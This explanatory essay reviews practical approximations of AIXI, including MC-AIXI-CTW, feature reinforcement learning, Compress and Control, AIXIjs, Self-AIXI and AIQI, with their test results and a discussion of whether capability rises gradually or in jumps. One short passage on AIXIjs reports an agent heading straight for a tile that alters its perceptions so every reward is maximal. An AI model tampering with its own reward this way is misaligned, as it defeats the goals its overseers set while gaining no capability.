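A prediction suffix tree determines how many bits of context to use, working backwards from the most recent bit. In an example from Veness and colleagues, if the last bit was 1, the tree uses no earlier bits and gives a probability of 0.1 that the next bit is 1. If the last bit was 0, the tree also uses the bit before it, and the probability is 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0. After the sequence 1110, the probability is therefore 0.3. A shallow tree learns quickly because it pools many cases in each count, while a deep tree can capture finer patterns but needs more data.

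### Averaging over all the trees

The agent averages over every tree up to a maximum depth *D* instead of choosing one. It gives each tree a prior weight of 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's structure. The description uses one bit for each branching point and one for each end point above the maximum depth. With *D* = 2, the example tree takes 3 bits and has a weight of 1/8. This preference for small trees corresponds to AIXI's preference for short programs and leads to a similar error bound, with the tree's description length in place of *K* and an extra term for learning the probabilities.

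The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with depth. There are 2 trees of depth at most one, 5 of depth at most two, 26 of depth at most three and about 10^181 of depth at most ten. Several experiments used 96 bits of context, and the number of trees of depth at most 96 has about 10^28 digits.

Context tree weighting computes the average without listing the trees. It stores one large tree with counts at every node. Each node *n* has a weighted probability for all the bits that have occurred in its context:

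$$P_w^{\,n}=\tfrac12\,P_{KT}^{\,n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{\,n0}\,P_w^{\,n1}$$

The first term is the probability computed from the node's own counts, without using any earlier bits. The second term splits the cases according to one more bit of context and multiplies the probabilities of the two branches. A node at the maximum depth uses only its own counts. Each branch's probability is itself an average of stopping and splitting, so the value at the root is the weighted average over all the trees. A new bit changes only the nodes on the path from the root to the current context. With 96 bits of context, that path has 97 nodes, and doubling the depth only doubles the work.

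Suppose the depth is one and the sequence, after an initial 1, alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 for eight bits. Without context, the counts are four zeros and four ones, and the rule gives the sequence a probability of 0.00107. With one bit of context, the bits split into two branches, four zeros that each follow a one and four ones that each follow a zero. Each branch has a probability of 0.273, and their product is 0.0748, exactly 70 times as high. Because the two trees started with equal weight, the odds are 70 to 1 in favour of using context.

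| Bits seen | Odds in favour of using context | Probability given to the correct next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 79% |
| 6 | 20 | 86% |
| 8 | 70 | 89% |
| 10 | 252 | 92% |

The prediction improves gradually here because the right tree starts with half the weight and the agent still has to learn how reliable the pattern is. A large tree, like the 50-bit program in the earlier example, would start with far less weight, so it could affect predictions later and more suddenly.

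The agent chooses its actions, so it doesn't need to predict them. It adds the action bits to the context without updating any counts. A wall that appears after a move left is therefore counted separately from one that appears after a move right. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) used a single context tree for all the predicted bits. The 2011 version has a separate tree for each bit position in the observation and reward, or 21 trees for noughts and crosses.

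### Planning by sampling futures

The planner, called ρUCT, builds a second kind of tree, in which each node is a possible future history. It repeats four phases until time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present, the planner moves through the part of the tree that it has already built. It picks actions by a formula and draws each observation and reward at random from the learned model.
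2. **Expansion.** When it comes to a future it has not visited before, it adds one node to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It continues with random actions until it reaches the horizon, again drawing the results from the learned model.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds up the rewards and updates the average at every node on the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. During selection, the planner picks the action *a* with the highest value of

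$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward that has followed *a* after history *h*, scaled by the horizon *m* and by the range of possible rewards, from α to β. *T* counts visits, so the second term is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried. Suppose one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 visits and another has 0.5 after 10. With *C* = 1, their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the planner tries the second. With *C* = 0.2, the first scores slightly higher. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the expectimax values under the agent's model, so more search can't correct errors in the model itself.

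The planner also updates the agent's beliefs inside each simulated future. This matters in Tiger, a standard test problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and finding the gold earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two sounds from the left, the tiger is behind the left-hand door with 97% probability, and the expected value of opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. The planner can find the benefit of listening only because it adds each imagined sound to the history before it predicts what follows. After each simulation, the agent reverses these updates to restore its context trees.

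### The test problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. Most came from research on agents that can't observe everything relevant to their next move.

| Problem | Task | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Reach the third of four cells in a row, with the same observation everywhere | 1 for the goal |
| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only which neighbouring cells are walls | 10 for cheese, −1 for a move, −10 for hitting a wall |
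| Tiger | Find the gold by listening at two doors | 10 for gold, −100 for the tiger, −1 for listening |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listening works only when seated and doors open only when standing | 30 for gold, −100 for the tiger |
| 4×4 grid | Reach a corner without any useful observations, then start again from a random cell | 1 for the corner |
| Noughts and crosses | Play against an opponent that moves at random | 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss, −3 for an illegal move |
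| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Play against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Kuhn poker | Play a three-card poker game, going second, against an opponent with an unexploitable strategy | The chips won or lost |
| Pac-Man | Eat pellets in a 17×17 maze and avoid four ghosts, seeing only nearby walls and whatever is in a straight line of sight | 10 for a pellet, 100 for clearing the maze, −50 for a ghost, −10 for a wall, −1 for a move |

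While learning, the agent took many random actions at first and fewer over time. At various points, the researchers switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The agent ran on a machine with two four-core 2.53 GHz processors and 24 gigabytes of memory.

### Results on the eight small problems

The agent came close to the best possible reward on each of the eight problems other than Pac-Man. The last column of the table gives this optimum where a short calculation from the rules can find it. The other columns give the figures Veness and colleagues report for near-optimal play.

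| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Time per move | Average reward | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | – |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | – |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | – |
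| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.056 |

In Tiger, the agent scored slightly above the long-run optimum. Luck could explain this, since meeting the tiger two fewer times than average over 5,000 cycles would account for the difference.

Some of the optimal strategies are not obvious. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent has to play scissors while the opponent plays randomly, and it loses to rock a third of the time. After each loss, the opponent repeats rock and the agent wins with paper, which cancels the loss. Scissors also beats paper a third of the time, so the agent gains an average of a quarter of a point per round. In the grid, the agent gets no information about its position, and its best plan is to alternate between the two directions that lead to the corner.

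The agent learned slowly by human standards. It makes at most five moves in a game of noughts and crosses, so 500,000 cycles are at least 100,000 games. Veness and colleagues reported in 2010 that the main difficulty was learning to avoid illegal moves, which lose the game at once. The agent needed ten times as much experience to learn Kuhn poker, even though the game has only three cards. This is probably because the best strategy earns an average of only 1/18 of a chip per round, which is hard to detect among random wins and losses of one or two chips.

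### Competition from other general learners

Veness and colleagues compared their agent with two others that also learn from past actions and observations without knowing the rules. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum published in 1996, groups histories into states and splits a state only when a statistical test shows that the split affects future reward. Active-LZ predicts with a file-compression method and provably becomes optimal in any environment where a fixed number of recent steps determines what can happen next.

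MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat Active-LZ and U-Tree on every problem where they ran. Active-LZ kept improving but learned much more slowly. In the 2010 tests, MC-AIXI-CTW played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, whereas Active-LZ was still suboptimal after 100 million in its designers' published results. Active-LZ also has to list every possible observation on each cycle, which made noughts and crosses impractical. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests took so long that the researchers could not run it for as many cycles. They wrote their own version of U-Tree, since no public one existed, and tuned it separately for each problem.

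On very small problems, the agent was therefore competitive with other general-purpose learners of its time. Veness and colleagues did not compare it with neural networks or with programs written for a particular game. The rival learners needed less computation per move because they looked up stored values instead of searching. At 12.6 seconds a move, MC-AIXI-CTW takes about 17 hours to complete a single 5,000-cycle test of Extended Tiger. These problems would not have been hard for a planner that already had the rules, but MC-AIXI-CTW had to learn the rules as well. In the 2009 version of their paper, Veness and colleagues note that researchers considered several of the problems challenging in the mid-1990s but could solve them easily by 2009.

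### Do the curves jump or climb?

Performance generally rose with experience, but not always steadily. In the 2009 experiments, the agent at first did not open any door in Tiger because its model was too uncertain. Later it listened several times before choosing, and listened again if the sounds conflicted. In Extended Tiger, its reward fell after about 5,000 cycles, because it had started to open doors while its model was still poor enough that it sometimes chose the tiger's. Its reward then rose sharply.

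More search also produced a jump in performance in Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues found in 2009 that the agent needed at least about 10,000 simulations per move to play optimally, and with fewer it avoided the doors. A 2011 comparison suggests why. The researchers replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner that used the same model and number of simulations but compared only the possible first moves and assumed random moves afterwards.

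| Problem | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1D maze, 4×4 grid and Kuhn poker | 0.50, 0.24 and 0.06 | 0.50, 0.24 and 0.06 |

A reward of −0.97 is almost what an agent would get by always listening. Opening a door at random loses 35 points on average, so a planner that assumes random moves will follow gives standing up a low value. The plan gets a high value only when the search covers the whole sequence of listening, standing and opening the right door. A better planner raised performance from failure to near-optimal on this problem but made little or no difference on the other seven, so the jump was confined to a single skill.

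The algorithm changed between the two versions, with similarly uneven results. In 2010, the agent needed a million cycles for rock-paper-scissors and 50,000 for the cheese maze. In 2011, with a separate context tree for each bit, it needed 10,000 and 2,500. Noughts and crosses still took 500,000 cycles and Kuhn poker 5 million. The new trees may not account for the whole hundredfold gain in rock-paper-scissors, because the experiments also used different exploration schedules and tests. Veness and colleagues say only that the new agent performed no worse than before and in some cases slightly better.

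One experiment contained a small loop of self-improvement. The planner's simulations normally end with random moves, but in the cheese maze the researchers trained a predictor on the agent's own past choices and used it to pick those moves. Better play made the simulations more realistic, which in turn improved play. With 100 simulations per move, the agent with random endings averaged about −1 point, as if it wandered without ever finding the cheese. The agent with learned endings averaged above zero, so it found the cheese in fewer than 11 moves on average. The loop increased the speed of learning and the final reward, but it improved only one component.

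On the eight small problems, the curves level off at or near the optimum because no higher score is possible. They therefore can't show whether the agent would far exceed human ability on a task with more room for improvement. The graphs also plot experience on a logarithmic scale, so a steady climb means each equal gain required several times as much experience as the one before.

Pac-Man left more room for improvement. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody has calculated the best strategy for this version. Veness and colleagues tested the agent after between 2,500 and 250,000 cycles, with 500 to 5,000 simulations per move. Its reward rose with more cycles and more simulations but stayed below 2 points per move. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and neither did the 2009 version after 2.5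 million cycles. This may be a plateau, but the evidence is weak because the published list of rewards includes no points for eating a ghost.

A second Pac-Man graph shows rewards during learning, when the agent was still taking random actions. The share of random actions fell from almost all at the start to about half after 69,000 cycles and 8% after 250,000. Part of the rise in that graph therefore comes from the agent acting randomly less often, not from a better model. The separate tests without random actions are better evidence of learning, and they also show consistent improvement. None of the Pac-Man results shows a leap to expert play.

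### What the agent can't represent

The agent's memory is 96 bits of context, which covers fewer than four 26-bit cycles of Pac-Man. It therefore can't build a map of the maze or keep track of which corridors it has cleared. This may be why it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, where its recent observations all looked alike. It also planned only four moves ahead.

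Many simple rules cannot be represented by a tree of any fixed depth. Suppose an environment gives a reward on every thousandth move and otherwise always looks the same. AIXI's mixture includes a short program that counts to a thousand. A tree with 96 bits of context makes the same prediction on the 500th move as on the 999th, so at best it gives the reward a probability of about 0.001 every time, however much data or search is added.

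The agent can need a great deal of data to learn even a rule that depends only on bits within its memory. A suffix tree must read the bits in order, starting from the most recent. If the only bit that matters is 18 bits back, the tree needs separate counts for up to 2^17, or about 131,000, combinations of the irrelevant bits in between. Each additional irrelevant bit can double that number, so the experience needed can grow exponentially with depth, while the computing time per bit grows only in proportion to it. The agent also can't apply what it learns in one context to similar ones, so it could not recognise a face that had moved slightly to one side. Veness and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or sound.

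Like AIXI, the agent has no model of its own code, because its trees predict only observations and rewards. An action that made its processor faster would have no value in the search unless recent history already associated that action with reward. The predictor of past choices in the cheese-maze experiment also lacks a model of the agent's code, since it only imitates the agent's moves.

### Which limits apply to other approximations

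Most of these restrictions come from using suffix trees, and other approximations of AIXI don't necessarily have them. Veness and colleagues suggest replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the history. A question such as "is a ghost visible?" can pick out just the relevant bit, and the weighting method stays just as fast. But someone has to choose good questions, or the agent has to find them.

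Builders can also combine model classes. If ξ₁ is the mixture over one class and ξ₂ the mixture over another, then

$$\xi=\alpha\,\xi_1+(1-\alpha)\,\xi_2$$

is a mixture over both. With α = 1/2, its total log-loss is at most one bit more than that of the better of the two, however long the agent runs. Adding a class that turns out to be useless therefore hardly harms prediction, though the agent has to spend computing time on it. Adding one that suits the environment could improve prediction greatly. An approximation's capability could thus rise abruptly when somebody finds a better class of models, even if the existing class gives only gradual gains.

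Wider classes can require a lot of computation. A known extension of context tree weighting removes the limit on depth, but generating a single bit may then take time proportional to the length of the whole history. Prediction with three existing larger classes of trees takes time exponential in the depth. The experiments don't show whether a much broader class can work with nearly as little computation as suffix trees.

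No approximation can include all programs or search every future over a long horizon. A short horizon also restricts exploration, because the planner in MC-AIXI-CTW chooses an exploratory action only if the benefit falls within its horizon. Planning further ahead takes too much computation, so Veness and colleagues added random actions. This was enough for these problems, but they expect harder ones to need a better method.

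## Experiments with later approximations

Later approximations of AIXI moved beyond toy problems in two cases, a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people and a few Atari games. The largest gains came from changing what the agent predicts or which features of the past it uses, not from adding computing power. Most of the methods they were compared with were also small-scale learners, so the results provide little evidence of how well the approximations would compete with neural networks.

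### Choosing what to remember

Instead of relying on the most recent bits, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter proposed in 2009, looks for a function φ that reduces the whole history to one of a limited number of states. A good φ keeps what the agent needs to predict its rewards and drops the rest. Each candidate has a cost in bits:

$$\text{Cost}(\phi)=CL(\text{states}\mid\text{actions})+CL(\text{rewards}\mid\text{states},\text{actions})+CL(\phi)$$

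*CL* stands for code length, the number of bits it takes to write something down, given whatever follows the bar. The agent uses the φ with the lowest total. Suppose adding the question "is a ghost visible?" makes φ 50 bits longer, shortens the description of the rewards by a tenth of a bit per step, and leaves the code length of the states unchanged. The agent should then ignore the question for the first 500 steps and use it after that.

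Hutter proved in 2014 that every environment has a reduction of this kind that still allows nearly optimal behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* notes that the theorem doesn't show how an agent could learn such a reduction.

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) combined the idea with context tree weighting. Its agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, starts with a large set of yes-or-no questions about the history, written in formal logic. It draws many random subsets of the questions, works out which answers make each reward likely, and removes any question whose answer makes no difference. The questions that survive often enough replace the most recent bits in the context tree. The agent ignores the first term of the cost, because states can be easy to predict but irrelevant to reward.

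Φ-AIXI-CTW matched or beat U-Tree and PARSS-DT, two learners that build decision trees, on four small problems, including rock-paper-scissors and a taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger. All three agents chose from the same set of questions.

The epidemic was a much larger test, on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts between them. Each person was susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered and had one of three levels of immunity, so the network had more than 10^1,200 possible states. The agent saw only incomplete and unreliable test results. At each step it could do nothing, or it could quarantine or vaccinate some of the most central people. In the main experiments, the agent lost 10 points for each positive test, 1 for each quarantined person and 0.5 for each vaccination. It gained 2 points per person for ending the epidemic.

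With a weak vaccine, the agent quarantined people at almost every step and ended the epidemic quickly. With a stronger one, it mostly vaccinated people but never learned that a third dose has no effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues consider its behaviour suboptimal except possibly in the weak-vaccine case. In a separate comparison, U-Tree and PARSS-DT did not improve.

The problem was easier than the number of states suggests, because the agent did not have to model each person. The researchers gave it 1,489 questions, mostly about infection rates and its own recent actions, and its success depended on which of them it kept. When they chose the questions with a random forest, a standard statistical method, the agent's reward fell during training. When they used their own selection method with the same learning algorithm and planner, the agent learned useful behaviour.

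### Supplying better models during a run

If none of an agent's questions is relevant, more data won't help. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore lets a human operator add models while the agent is running. The paper's agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, averages over a changing set of models and gives more weight to those that predict rewards well.

A new model starts with the weight it would have if it had so far predicted exactly as well as the whole set of models. Without this rule, it would start with the weight of the failed model it replaced. If that were a millionth of the weight of the leading model, the new model would need about 20 bits of evidence to catch up.

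The 2023 paper also proves an upper bound on the total squared error in the agent's estimates of future reward. The bound is proportional to *k* log *n*, where *n* is the number of models the agent has ever received and *k* is the number of times the model used for comparison changes. But the theorem compares the agent only with the models it received, which may all be poor.

In the tests, a program rather than a human operator supplied new models. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the model with the lowest weight with one built from a mixture of useful and useless questions. The useful share started at 5% and rose by 5 percentage points each time, so it would reach 100% after 76,000 steps. In a simplified taxi problem and in the epidemic, the agent's reward stayed flat until useful models arrived and then rose. It rose sooner than in a version without the rule about starting weights, and both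 versions did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT. In rock-paper-scissors, U-Tree learned more steadily, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally.

These curves rose because the researchers supplied better questions, so they are not evidence of a self-improvement loop. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts a huge burden of learning on the human expert. They suggest generating the questions partly by machine, which would shift some of that work to the agent.

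### Compress and Control on Atari games

When MC-AIXI-CTW simulates possible futures, small errors in its model accumulate with each step, and the simulations take a lot of computing. *Compress and Control* (Veness, Bellemare and colleagues, 2014) avoids simulation altogether.

The agent records the total reward that followed each screen over the next 80 steps, about five seconds of play. It groups past screens by the action it took and the total it then received, and trains a separate compression model on each group. To judge an action, it checks how well each group's model compresses the current screen.

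Suppose that after moving up in Pong, the agent has won and lost the next point equally often. The model trained on winning screens uses 8 bits to encode the current screen, and the model trained on losing screens uses 10. The screen is therefore four times as likely under the first model, which makes the estimated chance of winning 80%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, moving up is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

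A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so scores range from −21 to 21. The first three agents in the table trained for 2 million steps, equivalent to about 37 hours of play.

| Model of the screen | Use of the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Predicting returns | −17.87 |
| Lempel-Ziv file compression | Predicting returns | −0.09 |
| Counts of image patches | Predicting returns | 3.29 |
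| SkipCTS, a relative of context tree weighting | Predicting returns | Near-optimal |
| SkipCTS | Simulating futures | At most −14 |

In the last two rows, changing only how the agent used its predictor had a very large effect. Tree search with SkipCTS lost heavily in Pong and did no better than random play in Freeway and Q\*bert. Predicting returns worked far better with orders of magnitude less computation. Veness and colleagues are cautious about generalising from this, but suspect that their method tolerates model errors better than simulation does.

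The best-known Atari learner of the time was DeepMind's deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action from the screen. Its 2013 version averaged about 20 points in Pong, and Compress and Control came close to that score. Veness and colleagues also call their agent's play in Freeway and Q\*bert competitive. But they present the neural network's scores only as an illustration, because the network trained under different conditions and its published results didn't include Freeway.

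Neural networks soon overtook these approximations. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) credit them with superhuman performance on Atari games and at Go. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used set. Compress and Control was not ready for such a broad test, because its computing time grows with the number of possible reward totals.

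Simulation with a learned model also worked. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero combined tree search with a neural network and set new records on Atari. Its model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the screen.

### AIXI and its exploring variants in a maze

AIXIjs is open-source software for comparing AIXI with the agents that theorists designed to explore better. In the main experiments, the agents searched a 10×10 maze like the one in Aslanides and Everitt's tutorial, with a hidden reward tile that paid out three times out of four. Aslanides and colleagues needed several simplifications to make this work:

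- **Fewer mazes.** Even a 6×6 grid with two kinds of tile has 2^36, or about 70 billion, layouts. The researchers therefore either told the agent everything except the position of the reward tile or had it keep separate probabilities for each tile. Separate probabilities allowed for many more mazes at little cost.
- **Short plans.** Each reward counted 1% less than the one before, so an agent would need to look about 300 steps ahead to cover 95% of the total weight. The agents planned six steps ahead, which covers about 6%.
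- **Invented limits on curiosity.** The planner has to know the highest and lowest possible reward. One agent rewarded itself for improbable observations, and this reward has no maximum, so the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily.

Thompson sampling has the optimality guarantee that AIXI lacks, but it did worse in the maze. It picks one possible position for the reward tile and acts for six steps as if the tile were there. If that position is more than six steps away, the planner finds no reward and the agent does nothing useful. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides 2016), the thesis that introduced the software, reports that none of 50 runs found the tile in the first 50 steps. Thompson sampling still beat Q-learning with random exploration, a standard method that has no model of the environment. It also came closer to AIXI's performance when both had a tenth of a second per move, because it plans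 with one maze at a time, while AIXI must average over all of them.

AIXI did worse when the tile gave a reward every time than when it gave rewards at random. If the reward is certain, a single visit is enough to rule out a tile, and once the agent has ruled out every nearby tile, a six-step plan may not reach any of the remaining ones. If rewards are random, nearby tiles stay worth checking. AIXI therefore did worse with more certain knowledge because its planner couldn't look far enough ahead to use it.

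In the same deterministic maze, an agent that always acted on the simplest hypothesis did better than AIXI. The simplest hypothesis was that the tile was close to the start, which happened to be true. The agent failed when the payouts were random.

Two agents that seek improbable observations earned more reward than AIXI. Once they had found the tile, its random rewards were the only thing they still could not predict, so they stayed there. Aslanides had no good explanation for AIXI's weaker result.

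The two accounts differ on whether AIXI benefits from considering more mazes. The 2017 paper reports that it performed significantly better because it explored more, while the thesis says it earned less because it kept exploring after it had found the only reward tile.

In one demonstration, the agent could modify itself. A special tile altered its perceptions so that every later reward was the maximum. As soon as the agent was within six steps of the tile, it stopped searching the maze and went straight there. The modification raised the agent's reward without making it any more capable.

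### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the search over plans that forces other agents to use such short horizons. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that it gives more weight to policies that predict the agent's actions well. At each step, it estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then acted as it expects to, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

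Suppose going left earns 0.5, going right twice earns 1, and going right and then left earns nothing. If the agent expects to follow one move right with another 60% of the time, going right is worth 0.6. It goes right, follows through, and becomes more confident that it will do so again. If it expects to follow through only 30% of the time, it goes left and never finds out that it was wrong.

Self-AIXI can therefore build on its own improvements, but it can get stuck. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that it does not always converge to AIXI, even in a computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* suggests having the agent act randomly at a small fixed rate. In the example, a random move to the right would let the agent discover that it follows through. With this change, the agent's value provably comes within a small tolerance of the optimum, and the proof avoids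 an unjustified assumption in the original argument for Self-AIXI. These theorems are about ideal agents, so they don't establish how well a practical version would perform.

### AIQI, an agent that predicts only its returns

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, who wrote *A Model-Free Universal AI*, took Self-AIXI a step further. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and predicts only its own return, the discounted reward over the next *H* steps:

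$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here γ is the discount factor. The agent rounds each return down to one of *M* levels and writes it into its history as a label. This creates a timing problem, because the return for the previous step depends on rewards that haven't arrived yet.

AIQI solves the problem by using labels only at intervals of *N* steps, where *N* is at least *H*. If *N* and *H* are both 4, the agent predicts the return at step 21 from a history with labels at steps 17, 13, 9 and so on. The label at step 17 covers the rewards from steps 17 to 20, which the agent already knows. At step 22, it uses a second predictor, with labels at steps 18, 14 and 10. It needs *N* predictors in all.

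Each predictor is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses about returns. The estimated value of an action *a* after history *h* is

$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

where ψ is the mixture's probability for return *z*. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability τ, it picks an action at random instead. This rule, called epsilon-greedy choice, means that it never stops exploring.

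The asymptotic guarantee for AIQI requires the true return predictor to be among the agent's hypotheses, a condition that reflective oracles can satisfy in theory. It also requires demanding settings. For the agent to come within 0.1 of the optimal value when γ is 0.99, the theorem requires at least 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 steps and about 1,300 predictors. It also limits random actions to an average of one in 10,000 steps.

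### What AIQI can't learn from other agents

An agent is self-optimizing if it learns to act optimally from the record of another agent's behaviour whenever some policy could do so. AIXI has this property, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI does not.

The proof uses a game with short rounds. Playing action 1 throughout a round earns 1 point, starting with action 1 but failing to continue earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a small reward, say 0.2. The agent watches a player who often starts with action 1 but then continues it through the round only 10% of the time. Starting with action 1 earns that player 0.1 on average, which is less than 0.2, so AIQI learns to avoid starting with it. AIXI learns the rules of the game from the same record and can work out that playing action 1 throughout earns 1.

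AIQI's estimates therefore depend on the skill of whoever produced the data. If it learned from weak players, it would have to discover through its own play which moves a stronger player could use. This could slow its progress where experiments are expensive.

### Tests of AIQI

Kim and Lee built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, that uses context tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of that agent's original test problems, running each experiment eight times. To keep the running time manageable, they gave MC-AIXI-CTW less experience or search than Veness and colleagues used in 2011 to reach near-optimal play.

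| Setting | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW steps, AIQI paper | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW learning cycles, 2011 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 25,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW simulations per move, AIQI paper | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW simulations per move, 2011 | 5,000 | 250 | 500 |
| AIQI-CTW steps | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AIQI-CTW return horizon | 4 | 2 | 12 |
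| AIQI-CTW levels of return | 9 | 9 | 13 |

Kim and Lee present the rewards as learning curves and report that AIQI-CTW did better on all three problems under this limited computing budget. It chose actions much faster because it did not have to search.

The comparison supports a claim about how much computation each agent needs, not about the best play each can achieve. Some of the exploration settings also favoured AIQI-CTW. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW's rate of random actions started at 99.9% and would have fallen only to about 95% by the end of its 5,000-step learning period. AIQI-CTW had 100,000 steps, and its rate of random actions fell ten times as fast.

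The theorem doesn't cover AIQI-CTW as tested, because Kim and Lee set *N* equal to *H* and left out the extra steps the proof requires. The experiments are still evidence that the method can work on small problems without those steps.

### Infotheory and MC-AIXI-LLM

Infotheory and MC-AIXI-LLM don't yet add to this evidence, because no published test appears to compare either with other methods. Infotheory is an open-source project with implementations from 2026, and MC-AIXI-LLM is the idea of using a large language model as the predictor in an agent like MC-AIXI-CTW.

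A language model could represent far more than a suffix tree, but planning with it would take a lot of computation. With 500 simulations of ten steps each, the agent would have to predict 5,000 observations and rewards before every move. The Pong results also suggest that a predictor can be accurate enough to estimate returns but too inaccurate for simulation. A better predictor might therefore improve the agent's play only with a different planner.

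### Competitiveness and added computing power

Compress and Control is the only one of these agents with published scores compared with those of a deep reinforcement learner, and that comparison covers a few games under unequal conditions. The epidemic agents were compared with decision-tree learners, and AIQI-CTW with an earlier approximation of AIXI. None of the experiments involved language, photographs or robots, so they don't show whether these designs could compete in those areas.

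Added computing power produced one clear threshold. Aslanides varied the number of simulations per move for an agent that already knew the maze. The agent never found the reward tile with very few simulations, but did with more. It can do no better than reach the tile and stay there, so its performance could not keep rising after that jump. MC-AIXI-CTW showed a similar threshold in Extended Tiger.

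Selecting better questions in the epidemic and predicting returns in Pong brought large gains without a larger search. People found both changes, and each was tested on a narrow task. The results suggest that one new idea may suddenly improve an approximation, but they don't show that the improvement would extend to many skills. The experiments with Φ-AIXI-CTW and Compress and Control also didn't measure how performance changes as computing power grows a hundredfold, and a forecast of takeoff through more hardware would require that measurement.

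## Tests of neural networks as universal predictors

Large neural networks have far outperformed the approximations built from AIXI's equation, and some researchers argue that these networks themselves approximate AIXI. The case is strongest for prediction. Training a network on many kinds of data pushes it towards a Bayesian mixture, and in one narrow class of problems the largest networks have matched the exact mixture. It is much less clear that language models weight explanations as Solomonoff induction does, or that they plan as AIXI does.

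### Why training produces a Bayesian predictor

Suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a trick coin that always lands heads. Nobody tells the network which coin produced which sequence. A fair coin gives three heads in a row one time in eight, so among the sequences that begin with three heads, eight in nine come from the trick coin. The fourth toss is heads in 17 out of 18 sequences that begin this way, or 94.4%.

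Training adjusts the network to reduce its log-loss. After three heads, a forecast of 94.4% for another head has an average log-loss of 0.31 bits, compared with 0.38 for a forecast of 99% and 0.43 for one of 80%. The forecast with the lowest loss is the true frequency, 94.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but the network never has to apply the rule as a separate step.

Li and Teng define the general training objective as the average log-loss over all sources and sequences, which equals

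$$\text{Loss}(\rho)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\sum_{x}\nu(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(x)}$$

Here ρ is the network, ν is a source of data, and *w*<sub>ν</sub> is the share of training sequences from that source. ν(*x*) and ρ(*x*) are the probabilities that the source and the network give to a whole sequence *x*. No predictor has a lower average loss than the Bayesian mixture of the sources with weights *w*. A network that gets close to this minimum is an amortized predictor, meaning that training does the heavy computation once and a single pass through the network then gives an approximately Bayesian forecast. The network's weights stay fixed on a new sequence, so it adapts only through its context, the data it has received so far.

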